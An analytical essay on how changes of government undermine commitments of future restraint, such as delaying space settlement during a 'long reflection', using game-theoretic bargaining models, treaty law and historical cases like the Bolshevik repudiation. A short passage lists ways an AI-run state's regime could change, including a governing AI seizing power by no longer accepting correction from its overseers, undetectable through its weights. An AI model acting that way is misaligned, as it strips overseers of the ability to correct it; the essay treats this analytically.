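# How changes of government break promises of future restraint, and whether AI-run states would keep them better

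## Why a promise of future restraint is hard to keep

A restraint commitment is a promise not to do something in the future that the promiser will be able to do and may want to. A government makes one when it renounces a class of weapons, and a group of governments would make one if they agreed to leave other star systems alone until humanity had worked out what to do with them. Such promises are tested late, often after the people who signed them have left office. Whoever holds power by then may be much stronger than the signatories were, or may want different things.

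### The long reflection

The most ambitious restraint anyone has seriously proposed is called the long reflection. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online forum, gives the usual definition in its reference entry *Long reflection*: a hypothetical period in which humanity works out how best to realise its long-term potential. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord makes it the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or some equally permanent disaster is low and stays low. Then it reflects, and only afterwards does it act on a large scale. Guesses at the length of the reflection range from centuries or more (Ord) to perhaps tens of thousands of years (Hilary Greaves and colleagues) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in a 2018 interview).

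Waiting matters because some steps cannot be undone. Settling space is the standard example. A later ship cannot overtake one that left at close to the speed of light, and the first settlers can build industry and defences before anyone else arrives. While humanity waits, the expansion of the universe carries whole galaxies out of reach every year. Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that this yearly loss is small relative to what remains, so humanity has no need to rush. That holds for humanity as a whole, but a single power that waits also risks somebody else going first.

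The question may also arise sooner than talk of millennia suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, and they expect the results to include races to grab resources beyond Earth. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by researchers at Forethought, counts the settlement of space among the matters that could become permanent soon after such AI exists, and discusses deliberate postponement as one response. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned against permanently fixing today's best guesses about what is good, because they may contain errors nobody can yet see.

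Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson both argue that getting existential risk close to zero would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to come before. This is a good objection to the proposed sequence of stages. It is a weaker objection to the more modest view that some particular steps should wait, but even people who hold that view need a way to ensure that those steps are delayed.

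A world government could impose a delay by law, but it would bring dangers of its own. Suppose instead that there are several independent polities with no authority above them. A polity here is any politically organised community that can make agreements, whether humans, AI systems or both govern it. Each polity has to hold back voluntarily for decades at least, and a single defector with a fast enough ship can end the arrangement for everyone. A long reflection then consists of restraint commitments and whatever makes the parties keep them.

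### The commitment problem

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to take, or not to take, some action in the future. A commitment is credible if the other side believes the promiser will keep it. Game theorists use a stricter definition, in which that belief must rest on the fact that keeping the promise will be the rational choice when the time comes, so being sincere when making the promise is not enough.

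The study of war shows most clearly why credibility matters so much. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that because fighting destroys things both sides value, there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to a war. In his account, rational leaders sometimes miss it partly because they hide what they know about their own strength and resolve. The other reason is the commitment problem, in which an agreement that would benefit all the parties fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

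Suppose two states, A and B, agree not to settle other star systems while humanity deliberates. The reachable systems are worth 100 in total (all numbers here are invented). If both states wait, they will eventually share the systems and get 50 each. If both race now, they will waste 40 on rivalry and get 30 each. But both governments can foresee that in twenty years A will have engines B cannot match and could then settle space unopposed, taking 90 and leaving B with 10.

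B's government has no reason to expect the 50 it would get if A kept its promise, because when the time comes, A will get 50 by keeping it and 90 by breaking it. B would probably be left with 10 if it waited, and it can get 30 by racing today, so it races. Both states end up with 30 when they could have had 50. A's government is worse off too, and would gladly have bound itself to its promise if it had known how.

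Could A buy B's patience? B would wait in return for 20 paid now, because 20 and the later 10 make up the 30 that it gives up by not racing. If A has only 15 to hand over, the deal fails, and a promise to pay the remainder later is worth no more than the promise not to settle. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives this reasoning a general form. Bargaining breaks down when

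$$M_B > w + \delta\,(V - M_A')$$

where $M_B$ is what B can secure by acting at once, $w$ is the most that A can transfer today, $V$ is the value of everything still to be shared, and $M_A'$ is what A will be able to take for itself once it is strong. The factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, discounts later gains. With no discounting, the example gives 30 on the left and 15 + (100 − 90) = 25 on the right.

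This happens only when the shift in strength is large. In the simplest version of Powell's model, where states are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the rising side's chance of victory must jump by more than 25 percentage points before its rival prefers to fight immediately. In a later essay, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that shifts this large may look suspect, since a state that sees itself falling behind can usually move resources into arms.

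Historically, the mechanism has more often been a contributing cause than the main one. Fearon writes that before 1914, Russian leaders might have liked to avoid a preventive attack by promising Austria-Hungary that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia had grown stronger, it could have forced Austria-Hungary to give way and would have been tempted to do so, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon does not think this logic caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war. A technological lead of the kind that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could grow much faster than Russia's power did in the railway age, which is a reason to take the mechanism more seriously for space than the record of ordinary great powers would suggest.

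Space is also like strategic territory in that what the parties renounce is itself a source of strength. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to Stalin. The Finns cared less about the islands than about what Stalin might extract from Finland once he had them. An agreement that allowed A one scientific outpost at a nearby star could raise the same worry, if an outpost is most of what a settlement needs.

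### Stronger governments and different governments

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the two sides understand each other perfectly and, in his words, "motivations never change". He assumed this to show that trust can fail even between governments with steady and well-understood aims. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that A will one day have a different kind of government.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it alone acquired very powerful AI, could convince its rivals that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles. The first is a power shift, a change in the parties' relative strength that alters what each can gain by breaking an agreement. A penalty that looks severe today might not deter a country that AI had made enormously richer. The second is a type shift, a change in what a party's decision-makers want, whether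 or not its strength changes. In game theory, a player's "type" is its hidden characteristics, here its appetite for domination. Standard models of how states signal their intentions assume that type is fixed. But real governments replace their personnel, and people in office change their minds, so a signal that was honest when a state's leaders sent it can mislead its rivals about the state's next leaders. An appendix to the paper formalizes this with a restrained state that may turn aggressive before its advantage arrives.

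In the story of A and B so far, only power has shifted. Even if the cabinet that signed the agreement were still in office when the new engines were ready, and had the same aims, it would break its promise because it would get 90 by doing so and only 50 by keeping it.

The promise can fail even without the engines, when A and B stay equal for good and a race would still waste much of the prize. Suppose A's voters elect a party that regards settling the stars as a duty and further deliberation as an excuse for delay. This party values even a contested foothold at 60, more than the 50 that comes from waiting, so it launches. A is no stronger than on the day it signed, and the leaders who signed may be appalled.

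The two changes can also break the promise together when neither would alone. Suppose A's founding government cares so much about deciding jointly with B that it values a unilateral grab at only 40. It would keep the promise even after acquiring the superior engines. Now suppose its successor is greedy and values the outcomes at the original payoffs. Without the superior engines, the successor would also keep the promise, because B could match any launch and breaking the promise would lead to a race worth 30. With them, it would break the promise. B could therefore have watched A go through either change without incident and wrongly concluded that both together would be safe.

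A change in a state's strength can also help cause a change in its aims. Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach, and that past conduct is a poor guide because no official has ever held power on that scale. A state's aims probably affect its strength too. A restrained government may not build the engines, while one that wants to settle will pay for them, so B may then have to treat an election result in A as a forecast of A's future strength.

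B can watch for one of the two dangers more easily than the other. Inspectors can, at least in principle, count shipyards and test engines, but they cannot inspect the aims of a party that does not exist yet, and most of the governments that matter over a long reflection are still to come. A state that votes every four years chooses a government 25 times in a century. If each vote carried a one per cent chance of bringing in a government that would break the promise, the promise would have about a 78 per cent chance of lasting a century and about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If B votes on the same schedule and runs the same risk, the chance that both states keep their promises for a thousand years falls below one per cent. The one per cent risk per vote is made up, and elections are not independent lotteries, but even a small risk becomes large when it is repeated often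 enough. The problem is somewhat less serious for Patell and Guest, because rivals may need reassurance only until the balance of power changes again. In a reflection that lasts for centuries, the promise has to hold throughout.

Domestic politics can make a promise of restraint hard to keep even before any foreign government is involved. Powell lists the inability of one Congress to bind another among the reasons bargainers cannot commit themselves to future divisions, alongside the absence of any authority over states. He also describes work by Rui de Figueiredo on parties that expect to lose office and not return for a long time. Such a party may lock in a rigid policy, even though it would have preferred a flexible one, because otherwise its opponents will choose. An election in A therefore shifts power between A's parties, while B's government sees a state that is as strong as before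 but has different aims.

Fearon and Powell have worked out in detail what happens when the same government grows stronger. Much less is settled about a government that inherits a promise it would never have made. For a long reflection among independent powers, this leaves two questions. The first is how often new leaders, coalitions or constitutions undo the restraint that their predecessors promised. The second is whether AI could remove this danger, and whether the people who had to live under such a government would have good reason to accept the drawbacks. A governing AI, meaning an AI system or set of systems that makes a polity's main decisions, need not retire or lose elections. Its builders might go further and try to create a value-locked polity, one whose governing aims are very unlikely ever to change.

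## What counts as a change of regime, and what the law says survives it

Counting how often new governments undo old promises requires a definition of a new government. An internal regime change is any change in who or what decides for a polity. That includes Boris Johnson replacing Theresa May in 2019, which gave Britain a new prime minister and a harder line on leaving the European Union but kept the same party in power. It also includes the Bolshevik takeover of Russia in 1917, which within months changed the ministers, the courts, the property laws and the official view of what a state was for.

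### Five kinds of change

The kinds differ in depth, meaning how much of the old arrangement survives. Roughly from the shallowest to the deepest, they are:

1. A new leader with the same backers, as when Johnson replaced May.
2. A new supporting coalition. Different groups now keep the leader in office, usually because another party has won an election, while the constitution stays as it was.
3. A new constitution or a revolution, which changes the rules for choosing leaders as well as the leaders.
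4. The break-up or merger of the state, as when Czechoslovakia split in two at the start of 1993. The party that made the promise no longer exists in its old form.
5. A change of governing AI. This comes last because no state has been through one, and some versions of it have no human counterpart.

The depth of a regime change is a poor guide to how much it endangers earlier policies and promises. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the same Communist Party that had backed his predecessor, yet within three years he had agreed to give up a whole class of Soviet missiles. A revolution may leave a fishing treaty unchanged.

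In an AI-run state, at least five different events could count as a change of regime. Engineers may retrain the governing AI to change its behaviour while it stays in office. They may instead replace it with a successor model, which may share nothing with the old one except its role. Value drift may change the AI's aims without anyone intending it, for instance if it keeps learning from the results of its own decisions. New people may take charge of an unchanged model, and if it faithfully follows instructions, it will then follow theirs. Finally, a domestic faction or a foreign intelligence service may seize control, or the AI itself may do so if it stops accepting correction from its overseers.

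A rival could detect only some of these events by inspecting the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine how the model behaves. It would notice retraining or a replacement, but it might miss drift that built up in the model's stored notes, and it would not see new people giving the same model new orders. It might also miss an AI seizing power, because the AI's weights could be the same before and after.

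The comparisons with human governments are loose. New controllers resemble a new supporting coalition, and a seizure resembles a coup, but retraining has no equivalent in ordinary politics because no party congress can rewrite a sitting president's preferences in a few days.

### How political scientists count changes

For a long time, researchers who study human governments had lists of leaders and lists of switches between democracy and dictatorship. Neither is a very good guide to what a new government will want. A list of leaders treats Johnson's arrival the same as a change of party, while a list of switches leaves out every ordinary election that brings the opposition to power. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* criticises earlier work on how rivalries end for using such switches as a stand-in for turnover in the ruling group, because the two often don't happen together.

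*Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) introduced CHISOLS, a dataset that fills the gap. The coders use Archigos, an existing list of leaders, to establish who effectively rules each country and when one ruler replaces another. They then identify which groups in society the ruler needs in order to hold and use power. If a new ruler needs different groups than the predecessor did, the coders record a change in the source of leader support.

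The yearly count includes such a change only if the new source of support lasts more than 30 consecutive days, according to *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, a guide from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, which republishes the data. A junta that falls within a week does not count. The coders record switches between democracy and autocracy separately, so researchers can tell an election that replaced one coalition with another from a coup that also ended elections. The first release covered 2,412 leaders in 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). The current release runs to 2018.

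Coalitions count because leaders who want to stay in office have to serve the people who keep them there. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that a new leader who represents different interests from the last one may change the direction of foreign policy. They add that this effect is weaker in democracies, because the way democracies choose leaders and make policy leaves less incentive and less room for abrupt change. Their statistics on alliances, United Nations votes and sanctions support their argument.

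Changes of leader should still be counted alongside changes of coalition. Gorbachev came to power without an obviously new set of backers, so counting only changes of coalition would miss one of the largest changes in Soviet foreign policy. For a governing AI, the closest equivalent to a supporting coalition is probably whoever can retrain it or switch it off. If nobody can, the concept of a source of support barely applies, and an outsider would have to study the AI's aims directly.

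### A test for why a promise failed

Suppose a state breaks a restraint commitment ten years after signing it and has changed government twice in the meantime. The changes of government may have had nothing to do with the breach. The test is whether the earlier decision-makers would have kept the promise in the circumstances at the time of the breach, including the state's strength, its rivals' behaviour and everything people had learned since signing.

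If the earlier decision-makers would have kept it, regime change is at least part of the explanation. If they would have broken it too, there are three other candidates:

- A power shift. It would have tempted the signatories too.
- New information. The signatories would have changed their minds on learning, say, that the other side was secretly building ships.
- Cheating. The signatories always meant to break the promise as soon as they could get away with it.

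The test can be written compactly. Let $K(d, c)$ equal 1 if decision-makers $d$ would keep the promise in circumstances $c$, and 0 if they would break it. Use the subscript 0 for the time of signing and 1 for the time of the breach. A breach means that $K(d_1, c_1) = 0$, and regime change helped to cause it if

$$K(d_0, c_1) = 1$$

In the earlier example, State A broke its promise only because it had both a greedy new government and superior engines. The test is positive for a regime change there, but $K(d_1, c_0) = 1$ as well, so a positive result does not rule out a power shift as another cause.

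It is harder to decide what counts as "circumstances". If angry voters are a circumstance, then a government that breaks a promise in order to survive an election has done what its predecessors might have done in its place. If the voters are part of who decides, the same breach results from a change of regime. It seems better to treat them as part of who decides. A supporting coalition matters because it can remove the leader, and treating it as a circumstance would mean that almost no broken promise results from a change of regime.

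Evidence of what the old cabinet would have done is always indirect. The best evidence usually comes from what its leaders said and did in opposition or retirement, once they faced the same facts as their successors.

#### A leader whose position moves

A leader's position can change while he remains in office. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026).

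No internal regime change took place, since the leader and his coalition were the same. If his aims really had changed, this would be a type shift without a regime change. The test is whether the Trump of September, treated as the earlier decision-maker, would have said the same in November if he had known what the November Trump knew. If so, new information or new political pressure explains the change. It may also be that only his tone changed. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). These were remarks, not promises, and the public record does not settle which explanation is right. A foreign government judging an American promise on AI would have had the same difficulty, with no election to warn it that anything might have changed.

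#### A legislature that changes hands

The American midterm elections of November 2026 pose the opposite problem, because a dataset built around each country's effective ruler will record no change. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, but the same president stays in office with the same backers. Yet Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature.

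Whether this counts as a change of regime depends on the promise. If the president can break it alone, the decision-maker is the same as before. If breaking it requires funding, as building a fleet of settlement ships would, Congress also has a say, and some of its members are new. A new Congress can hold a president to restraint by refusing the money, but it can also wreck an agreement by refusing to pay for inspectors. It therefore makes sense to define the regime as the people who would have to consent to a particular breach, which for some promises is a much larger group than the cabinet.

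### Treaties bind the state

These distinctions mostly don't matter in international law. Under its basic rule, a treaty binds the state, which remains the same legal person whoever governs it. The best-known statement of the rule comes from a dispute about a dictator's bank notes.

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, overthrew the president. Tinoco then won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259, brought in a new constitution and governed until August 1919, when he left for Europe. In August 1920 the restored government passed a Law of Nullities, which cancelled the contracts Tinoco's government had made with private parties and the currency it had issued late in his rule. Britain objected on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in the cancelled notes, and an oil company with a concession to explore four of the country's eight provinces.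 The two governments asked William Howard Taft, the American chief justice and former president, to decide the dispute.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco could not bind the country because he had ruled in violation of the constitution of 1871, and that Britain had never recognised his government. Taft rejected both arguments in an award that the United Nations publishes as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). He reasoned that if a government had to conform to the old constitution to count as one, no revolution could ever produce a government, which is plainly false. The test was whether Tinoco had really controlled the country, with nobody else acting as its government. Twenty states had recognised him. Those that refused, led by the United States, had mainly objected to how he came to power, so their refusal was weak evidence about whether he controlled the country.

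Britain won on the principle but lost most of the case. The bank had known that its money was going to Tinoco and his brother as they prepared to flee. The oil concession was invalid even under Tinoco's own constitution, because only one chamber of the legislature had approved tax exemptions that needed the approval of both. The award concerned contracts and currency, but Taft addressed treaties in passing. He wrote that Congress can repeal a treaty within American law by passing a statute, but that an international tribunal would still hold the United States to the treaty.

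The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) turned much of this into written rules. Under Article 26, parties must perform every treaty in force in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not cite its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, even if a new constitution forbids what the treaty requires.

Article 46 leaves a narrow exception for a new government that claims its predecessor had no authority to sign. The predecessor must have violated an internal rule of fundamental importance about who can conclude treaties, and the violation must have been obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. Under Article 45, a state that learns of the defect but goes along with the treaty loses the right to challenge it later on that ground.

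Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, looks more promising for a government that wants to escape a treaty. But it applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. An ordinary change of government fails the first condition, because everyone who signs a treaty knows that governments change. State A could not cite its new engines either, because both sides foresaw them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a more likely trigger in an agreement to limit AI would be a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

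The end of communism in Europe tested Article 62 more severely than an election would. In 1977 the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and announced in 1992 that it was terminating the treaty, arguing among other things that the political conditions behind it no longer existed. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) because those conditions were not tied closely enough to the treaty's purpose to have been an essential basis of consent. A treaty explicitly based on a shared view of humanity's future might be easier to terminate on this ground than one about dams, though the requirement that the change be unforeseen would still be an obstacle.

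No tribunal has considered a governing AI. On Taft's reasoning, retraining it, replacing it or putting new people in charge of it would be a change of government within the same state, so the state's treaties would continue. They would probably stay in force even if the AI had seized power, because Taft's test was effective control, regardless of whether the government came to power constitutionally. A human official might still have to sign any new treaty the AI negotiated, because Article 7 of the Vienna Convention refers to a "person" who represents the state.

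### When the state itself ends

The rules are much weaker when one state replaces another, which lawyers call state succession. Article 73 of the 1969 Convention expressly leaves the subject open. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) was meant to settle it, but entered into force only in 1996 and has fewer than thirty parties, while the 1969 Convention has 119.

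Under Article 16 of the 1978 Convention, a newly independent state, meaning in practice a former colony, does not have to keep a treaty merely because it applied to the territory before independence. When an existing state breaks up or two states merge, the Convention's general rule is that treaties continue, but many states have not accepted that rule. Dumberry (2015) calls succession to treaties one of the most controversial issues in international law, and concludes that a treaty between two states continues after a succession only if both states concerned agree, openly or tacitly.

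Borders are the main exception. Under Articles 11 and 12, they survive a succession, as do certain obligations attached to a particular piece of land. The judges in the Danube case relied on this rule to hold that the dam treaty bound Slovakia, which was not an independent state when the two governments signed it. A promise to keep one border valley free of troops could survive too. A promise not to settle other stars would have trouble qualifying, because it is not attached to any state's territory.

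This gap is a problem for a reflection lasting centuries, because some of the signatories will very probably split or merge in that time. It also gives a government that wants to escape its predecessor's promises a reason to call itself a new state, as the Bolsheviks came close to doing.

### The Bolshevik repudiation

In early 1918 the Soviet government annulled its predecessors' state loans, including every foreign loan. It had already published the tsar's secret treaties and renounced the territorial gains in them. It was also taking Russia out of the First World War, although Russia had made a full restraint commitment in September 1914, when it agreed with Britain and France that none of them would make a separate peace.

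After the tsar fell in March 1917, the Provisional Government kept to the agreement for eight months, and even launched an offensive that summer with an army that was falling apart. The Bolsheviks took power in November and had an armistice by the middle of December. Russia's military position had not changed enough in those few weeks to explain the reversal, so the change of decision-makers looks decisive, at least for the timing. The Provisional Government might have had to make peace some months later.

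The debts are a less clear case. A ruined Russia would probably have stopped paying for a while under any government, but it is hard to imagine the tsar's ministers declaring that they owed nothing.

Britain and France responded in 1918 by citing the standard rule that the imperial government's commitments bound Russia and no later authority could undo them. At a conference in Genoa in 1922, the Soviet delegation replied that revolutionary governments need not honour the obligations of the governments they overthrow, and cited revolutionary France as a precedent. It also presented a large bill for the damage that Allied troops had done in Russia. The Bolsheviks rejected obligations selectively. In 1918 they had announced that they would keep observing the Geneva conventions on the Red Cross that the old government had accepted.

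The creditors were right under the rule that Taft applied a year after Genoa, but this did them little good. Britain recognised the Soviet government in 1924 and the United States did so in 1933, both without a debt settlement. Britain and the Soviet Union dropped their claims against each other in 1986. In the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of what French bondholders had lost.

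### Why a binding promise may still fail

Part of the explanation is that no court has automatic authority over such disputes. Under Articles 65 and 66 of the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to end a treaty must notify the other parties, and if they object, they must all look for a peaceful solution. After a year without one, either side can usually start conciliation before a commission whose recommendations are not binding. Hungary and Slovakia went to court only because both had agreed to. The court held that their treaty was still in force, but Hungary never built the main dam on its side.

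The remedies also work poorly for promises of restraint. Costa Rica could have paid the bank, but nobody can call back a settlement ship. Article 60 allows the other parties to respond to a serious breach by suspending or ending the treaty. If the treaty were an agreement not to settle space, they would then be free to join the race.

A new government may be able to abandon a promise without breaching it, because many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. Where a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still permits withdrawal, with at least twelve months' notice, if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In these cases, legal continuity means only that the new government inherits the promise along with the right to withdraw from it.

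The remaining reason to keep a promise is mostly reputation. Finke concludes that, in an agreement between great powers that cannot physically stop each other's AI development, the main reason to comply would be the reputational damage from a violation. In the 1920s, concern for reputation worked on Costa Rica, a small country that wanted ordinary relations with its creditors. Its government accepted arbitration and pledged the national honour to carry out the result. Reputation worked poorly on the Bolsheviks, who in 1918 expected revolution to overthrow the creditor governments and so saw little point in a good name with them. A type shift can change how much a government minds the penalty as well as how much it wants to break the promise, so a penalty that would have deterred the signatories may do very little to deter their successors.

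## How an expected successor weakens a promise today

A successor can weaken a promise long before taking office. If state B thinks state A may one day have leaders who would break their agreement, B must decide today whether to keep waiting or to act while acting still helps. B faces this choice even if A's present leaders are sincere and B knows it.

### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

Patell and Guest derive a condition for this decision in their appendix on type shifts. In their model, State A starts out restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by dominating B, and pledges never to do so. B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B holds back, A eventually acquires a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. B loses $c$ if it goes to war, a larger amount $V_B$ if A exploits its advantage, and nothing if A keeps its pledge.

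Now let $p$ be the chance that A has turned aggressive by the time its advantage arrives. Waiting gives B an expected payoff of

$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot(-V_B) = -pV_B$$

and fighting gives it $-c$. B therefore holds back only if

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

Suppose B would lose 5 from war and 100 from exploitation, so it will tolerate a 5 per cent chance that A turns aggressive. Suppose also that each change of government in A carries a 2 per cent chance of making the state permanently aggressive. The risk is 1 − 0.98², or 4.0 per cent, over two changes and 5.9 per cent over three. With a new government every eight years, B would wait if A's advantage were twenty years and two changes away, but attack today if it were thirty years and three changes away. In the second case, B would attack while the restrained government that made the pledge was still in office, even though the successors it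 feared might have turned out to be just as restrained.

The 5 per cent threshold applies to a rival that would lose little by fighting. In the earlier example about settling the stars, B got 50 if A kept its promise, 30 if both raced at once and 10 if A broke its promise later. B loses 20 by racing and 40 if A breaks its promise, so it can tolerate an even chance of betrayal. If each change of government carries a 2 per cent risk, that allows for 34 changes. A war that might go nuclear would also raise $c$ and make B more patient. B would also be more patient if it doubted that A would ever gain a decisive advantage, a doubt that Patell and Guest consider realistic. If B puts the chance of that advantage at one half, its expected loss from waiting halves, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent, and B can trust A through five changes instead of two.

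Doubt about A's present government, by contrast, reduces the number of changes of government B will tolerate. The appendix treats A as known to be restrained when it makes its pledge, but an aggressive state would have every reason to make the same pledge. If B is only 97 per cent sure that the current government is restrained, one change brings the total risk to 4.9 per cent and a second brings it to 6.8 per cent, so B will tolerate only one.

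It also matters whether an aggressive government is likely to last. If each change of government gives an aggressive A an even chance of becoming restrained again, the risk that A is aggressive on any particular date rises to about 3.8 per cent and stays there, so B can wait indefinitely. But this result depends on the model's assumption that A's advantage arrives on a single date, so B cares only about who is in office then. Once a state has engines that can reach other stars, every government it elects has an opportunity to launch, so a single aggressive term is enough for a launch to happen.

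### When the penalty would stop the successor anyway

There is a gap in the argument for this condition. The pledge in Patell and Guest's model is of a type that game theorists call tying hands: A accepts a penalty $m$ that it will pay only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive government would gain $V_D$ from exploitation. Both restrained and aggressive governments will make the pledge and keep it, provided that

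$$V_D \le m$$

Patell and Guest introduce the type shift to show how this arrangement can break down, but even aggressive governments keep the pledge under it. If the penalty is 70 and an aggressive government values domination at 60, B never loses $V_B$, so it has no reason to mind whether A turns aggressive, however likely that is.

A type shift therefore threatens B only if the new government values a breach at more than the penalty. It might be more aggressive than anyone had allowed for and value domination at 90, or it might be an ordinary aggressive government facing a penalty that has shrunk from 70 to 50. The condition $p \le c/V_B$ still holds, but $p$ should mean the chance that the government in office values a breach at more than the penalty at that time. This may be much smaller than the chance of an aggressive government. Patell and Guest make nearly the same point at the end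 of the appendix, where they remark that the original costs may no longer be enough to bind A's decision-makers when the advantage arrives.

They also give good reasons to expect penalties to shrink. Other countries usually punish a state for breaking its word by treating it worse in later dealings, but a state that dominates the world may not need those dealings. Voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary either, particularly if their country gained from it. The Bolsheviks showed that a penalty can also shrink because a new government doesn't value what it would lose.

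B can therefore trust A either because it has evidence about the character of A's present leaders, or because A would be penalized for a breach whoever led it. Evidence about character is hard to produce, and it loses most of its value when those leaders leave. A might spend heavily on a gesture of goodwill, but Patell and Guest show that in their model an aggressive state would spend just as much, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until its advantage arrives. If the penalty for a breach is large enough, B needs only a rough upper limit on how much any future leader would value one.

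Some historical evidence supports this distinction. *A certain gamble* (2023), a study of when interstate rivalries ended between 1919 and 2010, found that reform of one rival's governing institutions made an end more likely, while irregular changes of leader and changes of supporting coalition had no effect. The paper's explanation is that a conciliatory new leader may be insincere or may not last, whereas institutional reform changes the policies available to leaders and is hard to undo. Reforms towards autocracy had this effect as well as reforms towards democracy, which suggests that the other side was responding more to durability than to liberal values. The question is still open, since earlier research had linked new leaders and new coalitions to the end of rivalries. Ending a rivalry is also not the same as keeping a promise, so the evidence is indirect.

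### Bluffing, renegotiating and attacking early

Patell and Guest let B choose only between waiting and fighting. The political scientist Scott Wolford has used three models to study what else governments do as leaders enter and leave office.

*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) starts from the fact that successive leaders of the same state may differ in resolve, meaning their willingness to fight rather than give way. Leaders know their own resolve, but foreign governments do not know it. A leader's chance of losing office depends on how the leader bargains and how conflicts turn out.

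B spent years learning what A's previous leader would tolerate and must start again when a new one takes over. B has reason to make a demand, in case the new leader is weak and gives way. But giving way would reveal the weakness and invite similar demands for years, so even a weak leader has reason to refuse and act tough. B cannot tell this bluff from real resolve, and both sides may go further than either wants. Amanda Licht explains in Binghamton University's *Turnover test* that this is a trap because both leaders would prefer to avoid the fight they are risking.

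A restraint agreement could collapse this way even if nobody wanted to end it. B might send a survey probe slightly past the agreed limit to see what A's new leader would do. After only six weeks in office, that leader might order a fleet in response to a probe that a leader with six years in office might ignore.

According to Ratner, in *The Leftovers*, how dangerous a change of leader is depends on how long the new leader expects to stay in office and how little foreign governments know about the leader's intentions. Someone who expects to fall within months gains little from a fearsome reputation. Wu, Licht and Wolford applied this reasoning in *Same as the Old Boss* to disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007. Escalation was more likely in democracies when the opposition had just taken power, and in autocracies when the new ruler came from inside the old regime, as Bashar al-Assad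 did when he succeeded his father in Syria in 2000. The danger faded as the two sides learned about each other. Ratner adds that wars remained fairly rare and that democratic turnover was slightly less dangerous overall.

Researchers disagree about whether reputation is the whole explanation. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), which uses evidence from ancient China, emphasizes the domestic constraints that successors face when they first take over. Under either explanation, the weeks after a change of government are a bad time to test an agreement.

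In Wolford's second model, a successor can reopen whatever the incumbent agreed. Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, also assumes that the terms of a settlement affect whether the incumbent stays in office and that the successor may have different preferences about war. B then has to bargain with A's leader while thinking about A's next leader, and what it does depends on who that would be:

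- If a tougher successor is waiting, B may make concessions that it would not otherwise need to make, to keep the milder incumbent in office.
- If the successor would be weaker, B may attack in order to bring the incumbent down sooner and get better terms afterwards.
- If the successor would be about as tough as the incumbent, an incumbent who needs a good deal to survive may demand more than B is willing to give, and war can follow. B has little reason to pay for the survival of a leader whose replacement would be no worse.

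B might make a concession to help keep a hawk from winning A's next election. Suppose B expects an agreement to be worth 50 under A's mild leader and 30 under a hawk, who would keep only part of it. The hawk has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If a concession worth 5 would cut that chance to 20 per cent, B makes it, because the expected gain is 0.3 × 20 = 6. B's fear of a successor then strengthens the agreement, at least until the election.

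In the third model, from *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018), leaders differ in how well they would do in a war, so a state gains bargaining power as soon as a hawk replaces a dove. A sufficiently decisive war can also settle a dispute so that the next leader cannot reopen it. Under these conditions, the foreign state may attack while the dove is in office, even though it knows the dove wants peace.

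Suppose that A and B divide 100 in each of two periods. B gets 50 when a dove leads A and 30 when a hawk does. If B went to war now, it would lose 8 from the fighting but get 50 on average in each period, whoever led A afterwards. If a dove leads A now and $h$ is the chance that a hawk takes over in the second period, B expects $100 - 20h$ from peace and 92 from war. B therefore attacks if $h$ is above 40 per cent.

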